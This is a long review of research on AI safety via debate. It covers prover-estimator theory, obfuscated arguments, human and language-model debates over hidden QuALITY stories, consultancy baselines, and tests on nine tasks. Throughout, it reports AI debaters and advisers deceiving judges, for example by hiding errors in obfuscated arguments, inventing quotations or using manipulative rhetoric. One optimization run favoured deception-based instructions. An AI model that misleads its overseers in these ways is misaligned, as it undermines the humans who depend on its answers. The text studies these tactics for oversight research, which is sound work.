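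Take the false conclusion with one wrong step in 100, and suppose that the prover arranges the steps in ten groups of ten. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false but not why. It can say that exactly one group contains an error, which gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. When the prover picks a group, the estimator gives each of its ten steps a 99% chance. The prover picks a step and bets that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is correct and the prover gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, but in the remaining case it loses 0.99. The prover's average gain from these bets is

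0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0,

so hiding an error that nobody can find earns nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every dishonest prover, even one using obfuscated arguments, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average winnings low. Their guarantee that an honest prover can win also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. More precisely, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

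Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would disappear if a quarter of those positive results were wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure. Even if such an argument is sound, a dishonest estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being right, and the honest prover gains only 0.01 for showing that a step is right. The rules therefore reject some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that people should anyway distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. They suggested using proof-checking software for mathematical proofs, which often have this form.

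For *q* subclaims at a time, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one, because the proof's construction requires the true answers. The guarantee concerns averages, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong. The first published version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a version from July 2026 corrects the error.

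If arguments are robust enough, a second debater may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They designed single-adviser methods for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, which lets the judge check only a sample. If the result survives errors in 1% of the judgements and the adviser's computing power is limited, one method needs on the order of a hundred checks, however many judgements the computation uses. They cite a 2025 proof that no single-adviser method works efficiently for every computation that relies on outside judgements, because the result may depend on each one being right. Their assumption resembles stability, so an experiment in which prover-estimator debate succeeds on stable arguments would also need a single-adviser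 condition to show that the estimator contributed anything.

### A first attempt to train it

The theory behind prover-estimator debate explains the 2020 failure and also gives a new prediction. A prover that hides errors or cannot find a stable argument should have an average payoff below a threshold that designers can calculate in advance. Designers could then tell from the payoffs whether training had worked, without knowing the right answers.

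Guan and Hou (2026) describe their work in *When Debate Fails* as the first complete attempt to train models this way. Their debaters were small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, that argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages. A stronger language model replaced the human judge. The estimator also learned from that model's verdicts on individual subclaims, which is more help than the method is supposed to need.

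Neither debater learned much. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou argued that the cause was structural, because a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving models a way to learn it. They may be right, but their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to split a claim sensibly. They used little computing power and short debates, and the largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds. They did not think the result refuted the method, and they did not measure obfuscation.

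A test with people would avoid the difficulty of training models. Experimenters could give physicists, acting as estimators, a mix of the obfuscated physics arguments from 2020 and sound arguments of the same length. If the theory is right, provers should get almost no reward for the flawed arguments. Their reward for the sound ones would show how many honest arguments are stable enough for the method to accept.

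## Human debaters and a text hidden from the judge, 2022–2023

OpenAI's team had tried debates about a text before settling on physics puzzles, and it never published how often its judges were right. A group at New York University, led by Samuel Bowman, returned to texts and measured the judges' accuracy. In its three studies from 2022 and 2023, people argued over questions about short stories. Debate did not help the judges in the first two studies. In the third, debate did better than the method it was compared with, but by then the group had changed both the debates and the comparison method.

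### Questions about a whole story

All three studies took their questions from QuALITY, a data set for testing how well language models understand long texts. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read texts of about 5,000 tokens and write questions with four possible answers. Most of the texts are science fiction stories. Two groups of readers then checked every question, one with no time limit and the other with 45 seconds, enough to skim the text or search for a word. Half of the 6,737 questions count as hard, meaning that most of the readers with 45 seconds got them wrong. When three new readers without a time limit answered the hard questions, their majority answer was right 89% of the time.

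The hard questions meet most of the criteria Irving and Askell set out in 2019. The experimenters know the right answer, and at least one of the wrong answers is plausible. A judge who has not read the story can't work out the answer from general knowledge, because the story is fiction. A debater can't copy out the whole story, but can quote a sentence from it, and software can confirm that the quotation is genuine. It also takes little time to give the debater more knowledge than the judge. In the forum post *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), about 20 minutes spent reading a story stands in for expertise.

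Beth Barnes, who had run OpenAI's debates, expressed doubt in a comment on Bowman's post. She recalled that her team had not expected debate to work robustly on questions about what a story implies. Human debaters often don't know which words gave them their impression, so they can't defend it. The evidence may also be spread across ten quotations that each prove very little.

### One argument for each side

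In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the stories and defended one of the answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. They earned a bonus for every judge they convinced, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because those are harder to defend.

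The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations for both answers, and the story with those quotations and the arguments. No judge saw the same question in more than one condition.

| What the judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% |

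These figures are for about half the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. The order was the same for the rest. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they read the quotations had done better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter of respondents had decided to ignore the arguments because they found them misleading. More time would probably not have changed the results, since most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up and a pilot with 60 to 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

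The writers in this experiment worked independently and did not rebut each other's arguments, so the result is little evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns, so that one side could point out flaws in the other's argument. Bowman thought a longer debate would demand less of the judge, especially if the judge could help steer it. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano said he strongly suspected that debates of several turns could handle these questions, and that a failure would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning.

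### One round of rebuttals

The group tried a second turn within months. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, kept the old arguments and paid new writers to attack them. In one story, a spaceship has trapped its passengers and wants to deliver them unharmed. The liar claims the ship is taking them to bounty hunters, citing its mention of its "masters" and arguing that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. In the rebuttal, a new writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

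This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the best of a group of 32. They had up to five minutes per judgement and could look at the story throughout. They could also abstain. The payments initially made this worthwhile for judges less than 60% sure, and later for those less than 75% sure. The table gives their verdicts after they had seen everything.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, leaving out abstentions |
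|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Arguments and rebuttals, abstain below 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| No arguments, abstain below 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Arguments and rebuttals, abstain below 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and found that 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were meant to attack, so poor writing is not a good explanation for the result. They suspected that it was partly due to the questions. Some are about matters such as a story's mood, where both answers could be defended and one is only somewhat better.

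The judges also had little room to improve. With the story and the quotations in front of them, they were already right about four times in five when they answered. The writers could not reply when their arguments were attacked. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether one exchange of arguments helps a judge who also has a few minutes with the text. It doesn't test the 2018 game well, because debaters in that game take turns up to a set limit and can defend what they said earlier. In an update to his post, Bowman wrote that the group still had hopes for debate, though not on this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion.

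### Judges who could ask questions but not read

The same group used hard QuALITY questions again in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), but the judge never saw the story. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument.

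Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, then took turns. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. After every round, the judge put a probability on each answer, asked any questions, and chose whether to continue. The judge saw new speeches only when both were ready, because liars tended to take longer to write theirs. Irving and Askell had worried that human liars would give themselves away in ways like this.

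A judge who gave the right answer a probability of *p* after asking for *t* extra rounds scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who is certain of the right answer scores 0, one who is evenly split scores −1, and one who gives the right answer a 1% chance scores −6.6. Judges get the best average score by reporting their true beliefs. The small penalty for each round kept them from prolonging the debate until they had seen the whole story. For a judge who is 90% confident, another round is worth the penalty if they expect to be 92% sure after it.

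In consultancy, the comparison condition, the adviser's assigned answer was right half the time. The adviser could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge received the same amount of text as in a debate. Michael and colleagues also ran both conditions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, in place of the human debaters and advisers, but kept human judges.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
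|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate after human debates than after human consultancies, and they needed less text. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with a rough 95% interval from almost zero to about 20 points. That calculation treats every session as independent, although many sessions shared a story or a question. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the p-value rose to 0.049. The team began running debates in February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, when the participants already had months of practice at judging debates. Some of debate's advantage may come from that practice.

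The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracies. A judge who gave both answers equal probability at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored higher than that.

One reason is overconfidence, which the scoring rule penalizes heavily. Well-calibrated judges who say they are 70% sure are right 70% of the time. In the judges' final verdicts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points for human debates and 17 for human consultancies. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Such errors matter especially because, as Bowman (2023) explained in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the group could accept a method that leaves many questions undecided, as long as the confident verdicts are right. He said that after several months of work,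 judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

### How the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read the sessions in which the judge chose wrongly, roughly 25 of each kind, and noted the causes. A session could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
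| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Liar played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Faulty question | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a lying adviser | – | 52% |

Michael and colleagues think most of the mistakes in debates can be corrected, because judges can learn to wait another round and better debaters will find the evidence that these debaters overlooked. They expect the most common mistake in consultancies to get worse, because a more skilled liar will hide evidence better. They also estimated, from the debaters' own ratings of the answers, that faulty or ambiguous questions would limit even an excellent judge to an expected score of about 92.5%.

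But studying only the wrong verdicts makes the honest debaters look like the weak point, because when a liar blundered, the judge usually got the answer right and the session was left out of the analysis. Better training would help liars too. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily tell how much of their judges' accuracy was due to weak lying, because they would have had to invent better lies and guess whether the judge would have believed them.

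Obfuscated arguments were a serious problem in OpenAI's physics debates but not a significant one here. A liar needs claims that neither side can settle in order to obfuscate, and here an honest debater, who had the whole story, could usually look for a passage that settled the matter. The result therefore doesn't show that debate has overcome the problem Barnes and Christiano described.

### When GPT-4 argued

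With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The model was a poor debater. Repeated quotations made up 35% of its quoted material in debates, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at responding to its opponent. It was also a poor liar. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time. They were right only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer, because they could tell which side it was on when they caught it in a clumsy lie but were never quite free of doubt when it was honest.

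Michael and colleagues saw a trend in judges' accuracy, which rises from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with skilled people in debates, and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancies. This fits the prediction that better debaters make judges more accurate. The evidence is thin, because neither change is statistically significant and GPT-4 differed from the students in more than skill, since its training had discouraged it from lying. Later experiments with language models on the same questions varied skill more systematically.

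### Why one adviser became the comparison

Michael (2024) says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this study was the first to use consultancy as a baseline for debate. Consultancy stands in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give answers that only sound right. Consultancy is a deliberately pessimistic version of this, because the adviser tries to mislead the judge in half of the cases. Because of the even split, a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time in both debate and consultancy.

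Bowman described two safeguards in the group's version of debate. The judge should not accept an answer without fully satisfactory evidence, and an opponent is there to expose mistakes. If judges were strict enough, the first safeguard might be enough on its own. Comparing debate with consultancy addresses this possibility, because consultancy keeps the strict judge but removes the opponent.

The study included a lone honest adviser and a lone liar, which the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits lacked. Judges were right 60% of the time with a lying human adviser and 74% of the time with a single adviser overall. If half of the advisers were lying, judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest one. With debate they were right 84% of the time, close to the honest-adviser figure, and nobody had to know which side was honest. This is the best evidence in the study for the refutation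 claim.

The size of debate's advantage depends on how often the adviser lies, and the experimenters chose that. Suppose judges behave as they did in the study but the adviser is right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would then be

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%,

slightly better than debate. An adviser who is right about 86% of the time would break even. Michael and colleagues noted that a model trained on human ratings may well be right more than half the time. *Open consultancy*, a forum post, considers an adviser who chooses which answer to defend, and argues that this arrangement can sometimes do better than debate, for instance when the adviser is unsure what the judge will find most convincing. But if an adviser wants to mislead and the judge can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones, the adviser can make the judge wrong every time.

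Consultancy also deprives the judge of both the opponent's replies and the evidence for the other answer. To separate the two effects, the group would have needed a condition in which two advisers defend opposite answers without responding to each other. The one-turn study of 2022 used this format, but compared it with giving the judge no arguments.

### Excuse or conjecture?

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for succeeding where the earlier studies had failed. Their debates could always go on for another round, so debaters had to expect an answer to anything they wrote. Judges could ask questions. Judges also had no access to the story, whereas those in the earlier studies may have learned so much by skimming it that they paid little attention to the arguments.

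Whether these were excuses depends partly on the dates. Bowman and Christiano had both pointed to longer debates in April 2022, and Bowman had also mentioned the judge's influence. Parrish and colleagues had already called the time limit more artificial than they would have liked. These were conjectures, and the group tested them. The first attempt to add length failed in October 2022. If the third study had also failed, with practised debaters and judges who could continue as long as they wanted, the group would have had much less left to blame. The changes were progressive by Lakatos's standard because they led to a new prediction that came true, if narrowly.

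What came true was a prediction about the whole package, and the package had changed in many ways.

| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers, new ones for the rebuttals | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | Online workers | Selected freelancers | The same people as the debaters |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only |
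| End of the debate | After one argument each | After one rebuttal each | When the judge chooses |
| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | No arguments | No arguments | One adviser |

The last row causes the most difficulty, because debate could do better than an adviser who lies half the time and still not help judges who have five minutes with the text. The three results therefore don't contradict each other, and there may be no reversal to explain. The group could have checked this by giving judges in the earlier set-up a single adviser, or by letting some judges in the new set-up skim the story instead of hearing a debate.

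The results also don't show which of the three explanations is right. Length alone seems unlikely to be the explanation, because the successful debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, although both the debaters and the judge were language models. Michael and colleagues gave a more specific explanation, which is that the possibility of another round should keep debaters honest. Experimenters could test this by telling some pairs of debaters that the debate will end after three rounds and telling others that the judge may continue. If the explanation is right, judges should do better in the open-ended debates, even when those also end after three rounds.

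## Language models debating over a hidden text

Testing whether better debaters make judges more accurate requires debaters at many levels of skill. Michael and colleagues had compared only GPT-4 and people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made twenty debaters out of four language models and had them argue over the same kind of story. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and is the main evidence for the prediction.

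### The best of sixteen drafts

Khan and colleagues again used hard QuALITY questions with a right answer and a tempting wrong one, but kept only those that all the careful readers had answered correctly and most of the hurried readers had not. Both debaters received the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens, and the judge received none of it. Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the debaters wrote up to 150 words each at the same time, so they could reply only to what the other had written in earlier rounds. They were told to make a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third.

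Debaters mark their quotations, and a program labels each one as verified or unverified by checking whether the words appear in the story. The judge has instructions to trust only the verified quotations. With the first version of these instructions, model judges believed invented quotations as readily as real ones, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the judge discounted the invented ones.

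To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several drafts of each argument, usually up to 16, and used the one that a second model rated most likely to win. Like the judge, this second model could not see the story. It read each draft next to a placeholder reply from the opponent. The method needs no answer key, and it gives the honest debater and the liar the same help. In a variation, another model suggested improvements and the debater revised its argument, but writing more drafts worked better.

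The comparison was again with consultancy, in which the adviser could write 300 words per round, twice as many as a debater.

### How much of the gap debate closed

The main test used 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models available, played the debaters and advisers, writing 16 drafts of each argument. It also served as the model judge. The human judges were 21 paid workers, who gave 953 verdicts.

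| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not measured |

Without help, the model judge did no better than guessing, so it can't have won its 76% by picking whichever answer sounded more plausible. The share of the gap that debate closed is its improvement over no help, divided by the improvement from reading the story. With the unrounded figure for debate, this is

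(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) ≈ 62%.

Khan and colleagues found that debate closed 60% of the gap on a larger set of 400 questions. In the main test, consultancy closed only about 13% of it.

The share of the gap that debate closed is harder to work out for human judges, because nobody measured how well they would have done with access to the story. Khan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 89% for QuALITY's readers on hard questions. Using that figure, debate closed (88 − 60) / (89 − 60) ≈ 97% of the gap. But the researchers had removed every question that any careful reader got wrong, so 89% is probably too low. If people with the story would have answered everything correctly, the share falls to 70%. The 60% for unaided judges is also rough, since it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

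People judged more accurately in debates than in consultancies. The difference was clear when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could question the debaters or adviser between rounds (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates, which counts against one of the explanations Michael and colleagues gave for their own success. The judges were somewhat underconfident, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges had been overconfident. Leaving out verdicts with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

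Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with people before the main test, changing the models, instructions and word limits. They reported all seven. Judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, so the researchers don't appear to have tried formats until one worked.

### Rating the debaters

The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

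1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Each pair argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither gained from having the easier side. The rating scale set Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, at zero when it wrote a single draft. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, which means it should beat single-draft Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60 even with 16 drafts, which means it should win about 41% of the time against the same opponent.

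A higher rating does not by itself make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy by having a debater argue against a copy of itself. If extra drafts helped the honest copy and the lying copy equally, the judge would be right as often as before. So they also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. If the first is *g* points higher than the second, a judge of two copies should be right with probability

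1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400)).

The judge is right 50% of the time when *g* is 0, 64% when it is 100, and 76% when it is 200. An accuracy of 76% therefore means that being on the right side is worth about 200 points.

The prediction about skill depends on whether *g* grows as debaters improve, and it did. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. When copies of each debater argued 400 new questions, the judge's accuracy also rose with the debater's rating. Two weaker judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo on the same debates, but their accuracy also rose with debater skill.

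This result could easily have been the opposite. When a debater argues for the wrong answer, a model picks the most convincing of its 16 drafts and can't check any of them against the story. The researchers also used the ratings, not the judge's accuracy, to improve the debaters' instructions, partly because a debater that gives up whenever it has the wrong answer raises the judge's accuracy.

The range of skill was limited, though. The twenty debaters were built from only four models, so they were not independent cases, and the choice of model affected the ratings more than anything else. Going from 16 drafts to 32 brought GPT-4-Turbo no clear gain, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters trained at length to win. The trend was also weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, picked the drafts. Khan and colleagues answered that the main result still holds because accuracy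 rose with all three judges, only one of which was GPT-4-Turbo, the model that had picked the drafts.

They had also corrected for some of the judge's known weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so debaters that wrote 300 words had higher ratings than debaters that wrote 100. Strict word limits removed that advantage. Debaters might gain a similar advantage from a weakness in the judge that nobody has noticed.

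The evidence that debaters' skill affects accuracy is weaker for human judges than for model judges. People were less accurate when weaker models debated than when GPT-4-Turbo did. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although model judges had rated these 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things probably persuade people and language models.

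### Why more persuasive advisers made judges worse

In consultancy, by contrast, model judges became less accurate as advisers chose from more drafts, because those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that the models had more room to improve at arguing for wrong answers, since training that encouraged honesty had already made them good at arguing for right ones. The result for debate is more impressive given that the same way of choosing drafts helped those defending wrong answers most when they had no opponent.

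Some of the fall, however, follows arithmetically from how often the judge accepts the adviser's answer. Half the advisers are wrong, so a judge who accepts 90% of answers must accept at least 80% of the wrong ones, and accuracy can't exceed 60%. If the judge always accepts the adviser's answer, accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because the judge has to reject one of the debaters.

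This was close to what happened. Michael said in his 2024 talk that the model judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time, which made it far too easy to exploit. He reported that in a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge and trained debaters, judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved. The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy therefore partly reflects its gullibility. Human judges reached 78% in consultancy, which is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

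### Evidence or argument?

A verified quotation shows the judge part of the hidden story. The right passage may let the judge answer without hearing any argument, so better debaters might help simply by finding better passages.

Khan and colleagues partly tested this. They ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge's accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with both, and lowest with arguments alone, because liars could make anything up. The researchers still kept the arguments, since arguments are easier for people to read and closer to how language models are used. Parrish and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction with human judges in 2022.

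Other results fit this explanation. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to repeat quotations or make them up. Of the judges who filled in a questionnaire after an early experiment, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly, often missing one that would have settled the question. Only 26% went wrong partly because the honest debater failed to answer the opponent's arguments. In consultancies, 74% of the mistakes happened partly because the judge couldn't get the important evidence out of a lying adviser.

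The effect of the number of rounds is better evidence about the refutation claim. After one round, each debater has made a case but neither has replied, so comparing one round with several shows what rebuttal adds. The study by Michael and colleagues lacked this comparison. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Further rounds left GPT-4-Turbo about as accurate and made GPT-3.5-Turbo clearly worse. For these judges, then, most of debate's benefit came from the opening arguments on both sides, and rebuttals added little.

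Some evidence also favors rebuttals. The model that picked the drafts rated the liar's drafts less convincing as the rounds went on and the honest debater's more convincing, so lies may have become harder to defend, even if the final verdicts didn't improve. None of the people who answered the questionnaire said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also concluded that part of debate's advantage in such experiments comes from retrieving evidence. A forum post, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters*, proposes a stricter standard for choosing questions, under which a question is too easy to test debate if a judge can consistently find the answer from the sources that both sides cite. The high accuracy with quotations alone suggests that many of these questions would fail that standard.

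A supporter of debate can reply that part of a debater's job is to find the right passage. In Irving's example of two 300-page books, the honest debater wins by pointing to the page with the malicious argument. An adviser can also point to pages, but a lying adviser has no reason to point to the damaging one. On this view, the opponent helps by making sure the judge sees evidence from both sides. The experiment supports that claim well, but it gives much less support to the claim that an opponent can expose faulty reasoning when the judge already has all the evidence.

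Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their results apply only when debaters can offer evidence the judge can verify. Without the quotation checker, a liar could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. They argued that useful forms of debate will have an equivalent of the checker, such as quotations from trusted publications, simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also acknowledged that a stronger model may know things it can't cite, and that knowing more than the judge is different from reasoning better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls imitating the gap between people and superhuman AI the core difficulty in designing these studies.

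Before turning to QuALITY, the researchers tried debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These generally did not help, which shows how much the later result depended on hiding the text from the judge. They reported the failures in an appendix, and a reader who knows only the main result could easily expect too much of debate on other kinds of question.

Khan and colleagues compared quotations with arguments only for their strong GPT-4-Turbo debaters, so their comparison doesn't show how far quotations explain why judges are more accurate when debaters are more skilled. To test this, experimenters could take the debates of all twenty debaters, delete everything except the verified quotations, and show what remains to new judges. If accuracy rises with the debater's rating as steeply as it did with the full debates, the skill that matters is finding passages. If it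 rises less steeply, better debaters must also be arguing better.

### Whether the models were simply bad liars

Debaters with the correct answer may also have won because these models were poor at defending falsehoods. Those with a wrong answer sometimes conceded even when told not to. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions and choosing questions with a tempting wrong answer. They said it was unclear whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

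*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives another reason for caution. A model that has read the story usually believes the right answer, so it may argue for that answer more persuasively because it believes it rather than because it is true. Experimenters could test this by choosing questions on which the debaters believe a wrong answer.

The consultancy results count against the simplest version of this objection. Lone advisers got better at defending wrong answers when they could choose from more drafts, so the models could lie more persuasively. This helped them less when an opponent had the same story and the same number of drafts.

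### Later tests

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated the comparison on a small budget, without making the models more persuasive, and again found debate effective. The replication supports the finding that debate helps judges who can't see the text, but it doesn't test whether judges do better when the debaters are more skilled.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* by improving the debaters' instructions instead of their drafts. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven families, including rationality, appeals to authority and deception. The sets competed in debates over QuALITY stories. In most families, the less successful half dropped out and a model wrote new variants of the rest, for 20 generations. Ratings and judge accuracy had a correlation of 0.89.

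That figure comes from a run with a small model and only ten questions. The run also included a family of deliberately inept debaters, and the researchers removed its best members to keep it weak. Adding very poor debaters can produce a strong correlation even if skill makes little difference among the good ones. Reedi and colleagues called the result relatively weak evidence about optimal play.

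Style can also persuade judges. In debates over detective stories that the 369 judges had not read, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Reedi and colleagues saw a possible sign that longer optimization might reward deception. In a run with 100 questions, instructions based on rationality had the highest ratings for most of the run, but instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations of one run are too little to establish a trend. If deception kept winning in longer runs, a judge's accuracy should at some point stop rising with the debaters' ratings, and experimenters could look for that point.

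## Debates in which the judge sees everything the debaters see

A judge who can't read the story depends on the debaters for facts, but Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for judges who can see the whole problem and reason about it less well than the debaters. Before they turned to hidden texts, Khan and colleagues tried such debates and generally found no benefit. Later experiments have tested this case on many more tasks, with mixed results.

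### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 128 questions from each of nine data sets and reduced every question to two answers in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In three of the sets, including QuALITY, only the debaters could read a text that contained the answer. Five others covered school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, general college knowledge, and questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods, and in these the judge and the debaters saw the same thing. The ninth combined text with images, and the judge could see the images too.

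Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, played the debaters and the advisers. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debates lasted three rounds, with each debater choosing the best of four drafts. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with the judge alone matters more when nothing is hidden from the judge, because a judge that can already answer the question has no reason to use a debate that doesn't help.

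Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On tasks with a hidden text, it also beat judges answering alone, except for the weakest judge. On the five sets without a hidden text, that comparison varied by judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
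| Gemini Pro 1.5, the debaters' own model | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the two judges of intermediate capability. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so its results are weak evidence about weaker judges, and anyone could have excluded it in advance. The researchers called Gemma 7B too weak to learn much from a debate, but they gave that explanation after seeing the result. Even the gain for GPT-3.5 is uncertain, because four independent tests of a method with no effect have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

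Debate's win over consultancy is also less impressive because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged, consultancy was probably a weak baseline, with half its advisers defending a wrong answer. They suspected that debate did poorly against direct answering because developers train language models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates. If so, some training in judging debates should increase debate's advantage, which experimenters can test.

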